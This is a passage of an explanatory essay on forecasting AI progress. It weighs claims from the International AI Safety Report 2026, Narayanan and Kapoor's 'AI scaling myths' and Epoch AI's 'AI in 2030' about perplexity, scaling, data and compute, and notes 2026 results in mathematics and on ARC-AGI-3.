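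The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody can know anything about future progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030. It also warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Such a wide range of outcomes is a reason to prepare for each, but it doesn't mean that future progress is unknowable, that the outcomes are equally likely, or that slow progress is the safe assumption.

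In *AI scaling myths* (2024), now on their site AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the first mistake. They point out that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity, and they call perplexity more or less irrelevant to users, who care about new abilities. The first claim is correct, but the second goes too far. Perplexity can help a developer predict what users will get even if it is useless to the users themselves, as the chess experiments show.

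Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic about forecasting. It argues that once performance on a task has begun to improve substantially with scale, further improvement tends to be predictable. Its forecasts of abilities extend trends in benchmark scores, so the point about perplexity doesn't refute them. The report calls its forecast a minimal baseline and doesn't try to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because existing tests may leave out the hardest work and some show no progress to extrapolate.

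The two sides disagree more directly about whether the inputs can keep growing. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs that developers were already reaching the limit of high-quality training data, and they saw strong pressure in the industry to make models smaller. Epoch AI expects training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, so the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. It thinks synthetic data, images and other media can probably make up for a shortage of human-written text.

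Epoch AI gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem unaided as its example of a task without much visible progress. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game. But in the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels.
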